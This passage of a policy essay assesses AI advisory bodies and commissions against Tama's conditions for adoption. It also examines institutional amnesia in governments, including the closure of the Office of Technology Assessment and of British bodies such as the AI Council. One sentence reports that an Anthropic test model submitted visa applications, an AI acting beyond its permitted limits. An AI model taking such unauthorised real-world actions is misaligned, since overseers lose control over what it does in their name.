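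Russell and Benton thought that the committees' main influence might not appear in these counts. Officials know that a committee may question their minister in public, so they prepare for it while making the policy. If an official drops a badly costed scheme because the minister could not defend it, the committee has influenced policy without recommending anything, and perhaps without ever hearing of the scheme. This would explain why committees seem important to people in Whitehall even though ministers reject most of their larger requests. It is difficult to verify, because the evidence is mostly what insiders say about their own motives. Fear of public questioning could also stop officials from trying anything risky.

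The Institute for Government's *Select committees under scrutiny* drew on studies of three committees from the 2010–15 parliament and more than 40 interviews to identify six sources of influence. These include formal status and powers, which committees tend to use too quickly, and expertise and relationships, which the Institute thought they should spend more time building. It also valued predictable scrutiny and "pester power", and found that an inquiry can change what a department does before any report appears. The committees seemed to have little interest in finding out which of their methods worked. Departments had little reason to help, because that would have meant crediting the committees for the departments' own improvements.

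Most AI advisory bodies close when they report, so they cannot make officials afraid of future questions. The Lords AI committee of 2018 had closed before the government replied. The British AI Security Institute is permanent, but companies can decline its tests. The Commons committee that held hearings on the institute in October 2026 is permanent and has the power to call witnesses, so its effect on companies and officials who expect to be called back may be larger than its recommendations will show.

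### Five AI bodies on Tama's conditions

Tama's conditions can be stretched somewhat to fit AI bodies outside the United States. In the table, "executive" means ministers, their agencies or the European Commission. A body gets one point for each condition it meets and half a point for each doubtful one. The totals are only a rough guide, because Tama did not add up points this way and gave a crisis more weight than the other conditions.

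| Body | After a crisis? | Set up by the executive? | Narrow mandate? | Points | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthill, 1973 | No | Yes | Yes, one research field | 2 | Almost nothing to implement; the field lost standing |
| Alvey Committee, 1982 | No | Yes | Partly, one programme across four technologies | 1½ | Ministers carried out most of it |
| US security commission on AI, 2021 | No | No | No | 0 | 19 recommendations in one defence act; the largest failed |
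| EU expert group, 2019 | No | Yes | No | 1 | Most of its seven requirements became legal duties, at least in part |
| British healthcare commission, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes, rules for medical AI | 2 | All 44 accepted; almost nothing implemented yet |

Lighthill and the healthcare commission are no help in testing the prediction, because Lighthill made no real recommendations and the healthcare commission has only just reported. The other three ranked in the order their points suggest, with Alvey first, the European group next and the American commission last. Three bodies would fall into the right order by luck one time in six, and anyone scoring such well-known cases already knows how they ended, so this is only slight support for Tama.

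The prediction is less accurate about how much of the advice governments carried out. No disaster or scandal led to any of the five, so it implies low shares for all of them, yet governments carried out far more than 31 per cent of the advice from Alvey and the European group. The American commission's share was above 31 per cent if only its first 43 recommendations count, and below it if the October ones are included.

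The prediction might hold for Alvey if the Japanese announcement of October 1981 counts as a crisis. It alarmed ministers and gave them a reason to act quickly, as Tama says a crisis does. But if foreign competition counts, the American commission also had a crisis, since fear of China was the main reason for its work, and almost any AI body could claim one. Having a crisis would then no longer distinguish the bodies that succeeded from those that failed.

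The choice of cases is also biased, because people write histories of advisory bodies that mattered. Including the report that the State Department commissioned from the contractor Gladstone AI helps correct this. It would earn two points, for an executive sponsor and a fairly narrow subject, and Congress enacted none of its main measures.

### What Tama's conditions leave out

The American commission on AI and Solarium both drafted their own bills. Solarium turned 54 of its 82 recommendations into more than 250 pages of draft legislation, and one of its directors told FDD that the staff always considered legislation first. When the pandemic disrupted lobbying in 2020, congressional staff putting together the annual defence act already had Solarium's draft text. FDD counted 22 of Solarium's provisions in the act, and Tama counted 25 of its recommendations.

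Drafting bills probably helped, but it is hard to say how much. Commissions tend to draft bills for proposals that fit easily into a law, and Congress might have adopted those anyway. FDD's account also relies largely on interviews with Solarium's own commissioners and staff, who were unlikely to say their drafting had been useless.

Sitting members of Congress may have mattered as much as the drafts. One participant told FDD that having serving subcommittee chairmen had made "the big difference". Tama blames serving members for the failure of the debt commission and usually prefers people who have left office. They can both be right, because the parties had no fixed positions on cybersecurity and a chairman could put a proposal straight into a bill, while on taxes and pensions he brought his party's position with him. AI also began without fixed party positions but is becoming more partisan,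 so commissions may get less help from serving politicians than they did in 2020.

The European and Alvey cases suggest that recommendations are more likely to be adopted when the sponsor can act on them itself. The European Commission could write the bill and the Department of Industry could run a research programme, but the bureau that hired Gladstone could not regulate AI companies.

Sir Austin Bide's committee, which planned what should follow Alvey, is a good comparison because its sponsor, the Confederation of British Industry, had no public money to spend. The government took a year to respond. New ministers and the plan's higher cost also made adoption less likely, so the sponsor explains only part of the difference.

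A successor body can help after a commission has closed. Former members of the 9/11 Commission set up a privately funded project that published "report cards" on the government's progress and kept the recommendations in the news. Solarium's successor at FDD has issued yearly assessments. Britain had a stronger form of this arrangement when Brian Oakley went from writing Alvey's recommendations to directing the programme that carried them out. Hall and Pesenti wanted the AI Council to follow up their 2017 review, but ministers closed the council. Pressure alone is not always enough. The private project that succeeded the American AI commission has operated since October 2021, but Congress has still not created the digital academy that the commission recommended.

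No one has properly tested these three features statistically, and the five AI cases are too few to do so. A test would take fairly little work with Tama's public data set, *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009* (2013), which extends his original study by two years. A researcher would have to find out which of the commissions drafted bills, which had a sponsor able to act and which left a successor, then check whether these features predicted adoption after controlling for Tama's conditions. With so few commissions and six features to separate, only large effects would show clearly.

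Dahl also suggested testing the number of recommendations. William Webster, a former head of the FBI and the CIA, thought one commission had lacked influence because it had no single large proposal to catch people's attention. The AI bodies offer little support for this. The healthcare commission had all 44 of its proposals accepted, though accepting a long list may be easier than carrying it out.

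### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced a new American task force on AI on 4 October 2026, so Tama's study can be used to predict its result in advance. It is called the Super Intelligence Force because Trump calls AI "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel chief. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

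The force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It must settle how the government should handle the technology within 120 days, by 12 February 2027.

The force scores between one and one and a half points on Tama's conditions. The president set it up, which counts in its favour, but its mandate is very broad. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI, protect the interests of all Americans and improve their lives. It is doubtful whether there was a crisis. The force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, which is alarming but hardly a disaster or a government scandal.

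Strictly speaking, the force would not be in Tama's data, because every member named so far is a public official. It is neither independent of the president nor balanced between the parties, so Congress would learn very little from a unanimous report. Its strength is that members can order some of the work themselves. In *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*, Tama argued that presidents can use commissions to gain control over agencies, and a panel of agency heads that reports to the president and his chief of staff is well placed to give him that control.

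The force will probably achieve changes the executive can make alone and few that need legislation. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The advisers' question is narrower than the force's, so their report might be the more useful document.

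Michael is responsible for building a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. This is the item most likely to exist by the spring. The force's leaders have told companies that they will not tolerate delayed notification, but this threat creates no legal duty. An outsider could check whether a rule, a law or the terms of a government contract have made reporting compulsory, and whether the system has its own staff and money.

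Even if the new system worked, measuring its effect would require a baseline. California already requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents, and AI company leaders had signed a voluntary accord at the White House before Trump announced the force, so counting the reports that companies send to Washington would overstate the system's effect. A better measure would be the number of serious incidents that federal officials learned about only through the system, and what they did about them.

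## Interviews: why governments forget what they were advised

Counts of adopted recommendations mostly cover the first few years after a report. They miss what happens after the officials who agreed to an idea move on and their successors inherit an office or a rule that nobody can explain. Researchers call this loss of knowledge institutional amnesia. Stark and Head's *Institutional amnesia and public policy* defines it as people or organisations no longer remembering, or no longer recording, past lessons that matter for policy, whether deliberately or by accident.

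Official files don't show when someone failed to look for earlier advice, so most of the evidence on why governments forget it comes from interviews with people who have worked there.

### Pollitt's argument

In his inaugural lecture at Erasmus University in Rotterdam, published as *Institutional Amnesia* (Pollitt, 2000), the public management scholar Christopher Pollitt argued that public bodies were becoming less able and less willing to use their own experience. This was happening although computers let them store far more of it. An organisation might fail to record a decision, lose the record, keep it somewhere nobody could reach quickly, or have it to hand and never think of looking.

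Pollitt gave four causes. First, governments reorganised more often, so new bodies lost touch with the files and staff of the old ones. Britain's National Health Service had major reorganisations in 1982, 1984, 1989–91, 1995 and 1997–98. Second, records moved from paper to computers, then between kinds of software, and some disappeared at each move. Third, fewer people spent their whole careers in public service. These three caused forgetting by accident, but the fourth, a fashion for radical change, made it respectable. A new hospital chief executive proudly told Pollitt that within 18 months she had removed all but one of the existing directors and would soon be rid of the last.

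The causes also reinforce one another. Pollitt asked a senior European Commission official why planners of some new programmes had made so little use of evaluations of similar earlier ones. She replied that the Commission had plenty of archives but staff had no time to consult them. Ambitious officials moved every three years or so, and some of their successors did not know the records existed.

He expected task forces and project teams to be especially forgetful, because precedent has little influence on them and they keep records in a hurry. Most AI advisory bodies are temporary groups of this sort.

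Pollitt wrote that nobody could estimate the extent of institutional amnesia because "the research has not been done". His one count was of index entries in ten books on public management, where 58 related to change, 46 to learning and one to memory. The count is evidence only of what scholars wrote about. He based his case that governments had become more forgetful on interviews, other people's studies and a plausible argument.

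Reorganisation is still common. In late 2025, New Zealand's Public Service Commissioner reported on isolated departments, slow adoption of digital technology and wasted money, problems that reviews had identified for years. Naschitzki (2026), in *Stuck on repeat*, compared the usual response, reorganisation, to replacing the kitchen every year in order to change one's diet.

### A hundred interviews about four disasters

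In *Explaining institutional amnesia in government* (2019), Alastair Stark, a political scientist at the University of Queensland, drew on 100 interviews with ministers, policy officials and public-sector leaders in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. Each interviewee had been involved with one of four public inquiries, which covered the 2007 floods in England, the 2009 bushfires that killed 173 people in the Australian state of Victoria, the 2011 earthquake that killed 185 in Christchurch, and the SARS outbreak that killed 44 in Ontario. Governments had strong reasons to remember these events, which makes any forgetting more significant.

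*Why government agencies forget* (2019), published by the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG), summarises his findings. Interviewees most often blamed staff turnover and reorganisation. They also said that some organisations could not build reforms into their existing rules. For example, lessons about floods, fires and earthquakes all had to fit into complicated planning law, and officials were already forgetting some of them. The third explanation was that elections, media pressure and short public attention gave ministers little reason to remember, and that some forgetting was strategic. The fourth was a lack of storytellers who could explain to newcomers what had happened and why the rules looked as they did.

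Stark also found that agencies forget at different speeds.

| Kind of body | Speed of forgetting | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Central agency, close to the prime minister | Fastest | Ambitious officials pass through on their way to promotion |
| Line department, responsible for one area of policy | Slower | Outside groups remember for it if they keep repeating a consistent message |
| Expert agency | Slowest | Specialists stay to develop their skills and see keeping memory alive as part of the job |

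The table rests on fewer interviews than it might seem. If Stark had spread 100 interviews evenly across four countries and three kinds of body, he would have had about eight for each combination. Interviewees also had to judge what their organisations had forgotten, which is difficult, and officials may be too ready to say that ministers have no memory. Still, the explanations are specific enough to apply to AI policy.

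Among outside groups in British AI policy, the copyright owners who opposed looser rules on data mining probably remember past advice best. The people who wanted a narrow exception for scientific journals have been much less vocal.

Britain's latest reorganisation looks unwise by Stark's account. On 22 July 2026 the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* announced the end of DSIT, the science department Rishi Sunak had created in 2023. Responsibility for AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office, the kind of central agency that forgets fastest. The institute may be safe, since its staff are specialists whichever department they belong to, but the strategy team has less protection.

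Koopman (2026) reports in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that, seven weeks later, ministers admitted that a "small number of policy areas" had still not been assigned to a department and that some staff did not know where they would work. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, the Institute for Government's Dunlop argued that the department had just got through the disruption of its own creation. She added that the Government Digital Service had struggled to modernise public services when it was last in the Cabinet Office, which the government seems to have overlooked when it moved AI adoption there.

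Some knowledge did move with the people. Narayan, the AI minister, had held a junior post in the old department since September 2025 (Privacy Laws & Business, *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*), so he brought a little over ten months' experience. Many ministers whom the Institute for Government (2026) interviewed also valued the civil service's institutional expertise.

### Files and stories

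In *Singular Memory or Institutional Memories?*, Corbett, Grube and colleagues argued that Pollitt and others mistakenly treated institutional memory as "static", a record that a department stores and retrieves. They thought officials combine documents with their own experience to make stories about what happened, and share these with companies, charities and other departments. This "dynamic" memory changes with each retelling, and a government that improved its filing would still lose it if people stopped talking to one another.

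Researchers interviewed 40 people about four policies: British plans for zero-carbon homes, smart electricity meters in Victoria, family violence in Tasmania, and cooperation between New Zealand's justice agencies. In Tasmania, a task force planning its work could have used a checklist from an earlier bushfire task force. The checklist was on file, but it hadn't come up in conversation, and somebody remembered it only afterwards.

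The British government dropped its zero-carbon policy in 2015, a year before it was due to take effect. Much of the expertise lay with the Zero Carbon Hub, which government and industry had funded jointly. When the Hub closed, there was money to keep its publications online, and its director started a company with the same technical team. A former senior civil servant told the researchers that ambitious officials learn a subject and quickly move on, so experts can pursue their subject more easily elsewhere.

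The New Zealand case fits the older view better. The justice agencies had a large secretariat, regular meetings and careful minutes, and a manager there thought that solid procedures could outlast the people who ran them. Corbett and colleagues accept that files are still necessary but argue that they are not enough.

Grube also doubts that governments ever had the good memory they have supposedly lost. Cosstick (2021), in *Is institutional memory in decline?*, reports a talk in which he noted that the Fulton Report on the civil service had already criticised high staff turnover in 1968. Turnover is high now in some departments. In 2016–17, departments lost between 10 and 45 per cent of their senior civil servants. But Grube admitted that researchers "don't really know what happens when institutional memory changes in government".

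Stories can be wrong, and Corbett and colleagues acknowledge that people with an interest in a bad story may keep it alive. The familiar story that the Lighthill report killed British AI research goes well beyond the evidence, and the 1982 review that favoured rebuilding Edinburgh's department is far less well known. An official who heard about the Lighthill report only from colleagues would probably learn the wrong lesson.

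The two schools have since collaborated. *Memory and Institutional Amnesia in Government* (Stark, Gajurel and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Corbett and Grube, compares Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The first part covers formal institutions and the second covers culture and storytelling, so the remaining disagreement seems to be about emphasis.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

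Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 as a permanent body to advise legislators on new technology, and ended its funding in 1995 (Congressional Research Service, *Technology Assessment in Congress*, 2006). Republicans had just won control of both chambers and had promised to spend less on Congress itself. In 1985 the office had published a report on information technology research that covered AI and the competing programmes in Japan and Europe.

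The office had never fully settled whom it worked for. Its second director, Russell Peterson, a former Republican governor of Delaware, wanted it to set its own priorities and lead national technology policy. The encyclopedia article *Office of Technology Assessment* says he was reluctant to serve merely as an adjunct to congressional committees. But the committees were its customers, and politicians are less likely to protect an advisory body from budget cuts when it studies subjects they did not choose.

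The Office of Technology Assessment's reports survived because Princeton University put them online, but Congress lost the staff who could have told a new member which parts of an old study still applied. Congress later asked its auditors at the GAO to do similar work. The GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, fewer than one a year, according to *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Sargent, 2020). In 2019, 24 years after Congress closed the original office, the GAO set up a new science office with 49 analysts and plans for 140, which would make it roughly as large as the old one.

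When Congress commissioned a review of its scientific advice, the reviewers recommended strengthening the GAO and the Congressional Research Service. They did not evaluate restoring the old office, because Congress had been building up the GAO since 2002. That was a sensible way to limit the work, but it meant that the review never compared the old office with its replacement.

### Three British bodies

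Britain has closed or merged AI bodies much faster, though it has kept most of their documents.

| Body | What ministers did | What is still online |
|---|---|---|
| AI Council | Ended it in 2023 when members' terms ran out | Three reports and its minutes, on its official page |
| Office for AI | Absorbed it into DSIT's AI policy directorate and dropped the name | Its publications, on DSIT's pages |
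| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | Renamed it in 2024 and split it up in 2025 | Old posts, on a blog that is no longer updated |

The AI Council met for the last time on 21 June 2023, with the technology secretary and the AI minister present (minutes of the AI Council, 2023). The department said that members' fixed terms were ending and that a wider group of expert advisers would replace them and complement the new Foundation Model Taskforce (UK government, *AI Council*, 2023). In October, the minister Paul Scully was still describing the group in the future tense (Parallel Parliament, *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*, 2023).

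The Office for Artificial Intelligence oversaw the 2021 National AI Strategy and served as the council's secretariat. After it stopped being a separate office, its work continued inside DSIT until that department closed too.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, set up in 2018, lost its advisory board on 9 September 2023. The interim chair, the Cambridge computer scientist Neil Lawrence, said "there was no conversation with me" before the decision, according to Computer Weekly (2023). The government also ended his role on the AI Council that summer.

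The following February the centre became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, although a minister later told an MP that its remit had not changed (Parallel Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, 2025). In January 2025 the department divided the unit's work among other teams (Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology*, 2025). Work on ethics in public services went to the Government Digital Service, work on checking commercial AI systems went to the AI Opportunities Unit, and the survey team joined a group concerned with digital inclusion (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Now that DSIT has been broken up, these teams probably answer to different ministers.

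Some of the unit's work outlived it. According to Williams's entry *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, updated in January 2026, a new ethics framework for government was meant to be used alongside the unit's Model for Responsible Innovation. But Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reports that by May, DSIT had redirected its work on ethics guidance towards replacing old computer systems.

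Lost records are therefore a small part of the British problem, with one exception. In December 2022 the AI Council sent ministers a memo urging rapid action on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. A subgroup under Lawrence followed it with a briefing, AI Council's *The UK foundation Models Opportunity* (2023). The briefing is on an academic group's website but not among the three reports listed on the council's official page, UK government's *AI Council*. An official who relied on that page would not learn that the council had called for action four months before ministers created the Foundation Model Taskforce. The launch of ChatGPT would have alerted ministers anyway, but the council may have helped to bring about the taskforce, which the government then cited when closing the council.

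### Old names in new strategies

A direct way to test whether governments remember earlier programmes is to search for them by name in recent AI strategies. The American research plan of 2023 and the French strategy document of 2025 both acknowledged their immediate predecessors, but Canada's 2026 strategy left its 2017 predecessor out of the chapter on the state of AI in the country. Governments seem more willing to mention a predecessor when it makes them look good, although three countries are too few to establish a pattern.

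It is not yet known whether the new strategies mention Alvey or the Fifth Generation. A full-text search would settle this quickly, but the results would need careful interpretation. Officials may know Alvey well and leave it out because a strategy is partly an advertisement, or they may include the name mainly for appearance.

A more revealing test is whether a strategy deals with what earlier evaluators found. Canada and France both put their first AI money largely into research and then found businesses slow to use the results, a problem Alvey's evaluators might have warned them about. This is weak evidence of forgetting, because the Canadians and the French may never have read the British evaluation. Clifford's 2025 plan did pay attention to adoption, which is consistent with Alvey's lesson but doesn't show that he learned it from Alvey.

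### The case for forgetting

Some researchers and officials also see benefits in forgetting. *Institutional Amnesia in Government* (Stark, 2024) reviews research on companies suggesting that staff who keep old routines only partly adopt new ones, so managers should help them unlearn. Turnover brings in new ideas, and officials who change jobs spread what they know. Some scholars expect a little turnover to improve performance and a lot to reduce it. One of the Tasmanian officials warned against rejecting an idea because "we tried this and it didn't work then".

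People now use machine translation every day, despite the ALPAC committee's discouraging verdict on it in 1966. A research funder who had never heard of ALPAC would have been better placed to support the work than one who remembered the verdict.

But ALPAC also gave its reasons, and anyone could have repeated its comparison with human translators later. Lighthill's doubts about general-purpose AI rested on the limits of the computers and methods of his day, which have changed. A funder who remembered these reasons as well as the verdicts would have known when to look again. Forgetting everything might have led a funder to back the same methods too early. Stark makes a similar argument. He accepts that governments need to escape bad habits but wants them to remember why they do things, and he does not think anyone can calculate how much they should forget.

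### Remedies

An independent monitor has the best support in the interviews. Victoria appointed one to check how the state carried out the recommendations of its bushfire inquiry, and Stark credits it with ensuring that officials kept their commitments. No British AI review has had such a monitor. One drawback is that monitors usually close when the list of recommendations is finished, which may be just when people begin to forget.

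A legal duty to report is a cheaper way to preserve advice. The report on copyright and AI that ministers promised to get the data bill passed settled nothing, but officials had to assemble the evidence and leave it where their successors could find it. The group of advisers meant to replace the AI Council was announced in a press notice and had no legal basis.

Public trackers remain available when staff change, but they record what a department did and seldom why. Marking a recommendation as complete may even make it easier to forget, because nobody then has a reason to look at it again. Some of the people Corbett and colleagues interviewed preferred a searchable set of linked public documents that users could correct, like Wikipedia. Such a site would have made the AI Council's last briefing easier to find.

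Successor bodies keep people together, which matters if memory depends on conversation. The Special Competitive Studies Project did this for the American AI commission, and the Zero Carbon Hub's director did it with his company, but the government had no obligation to listen to either. A public successor has more authority but is as easy to close as the original. At an Australian meeting in June 2026, officials described teams set up to study long-term trends that did good work and then disappeared when budgets tightened or a new government arrived (ANZSOG 2026).

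The remaining option is to keep the same staff for longer. British officials usually have to change jobs to be promoted, and one told Allott, for Civil Service World, that they "move on to move up". Paying people more to stay in post would remove that incentive, and the Institute for Government has proposed holding the heads of departments to targets for turnover. Corbett and colleagues would accept mixing a few experienced staff with newcomers on every project, which is easier to arrange and keeps some of the benefits of turnover. Either approach will be harder in AI than in flood defence, because the specialists governments most need to keep can earn far more at the companies they are studying.
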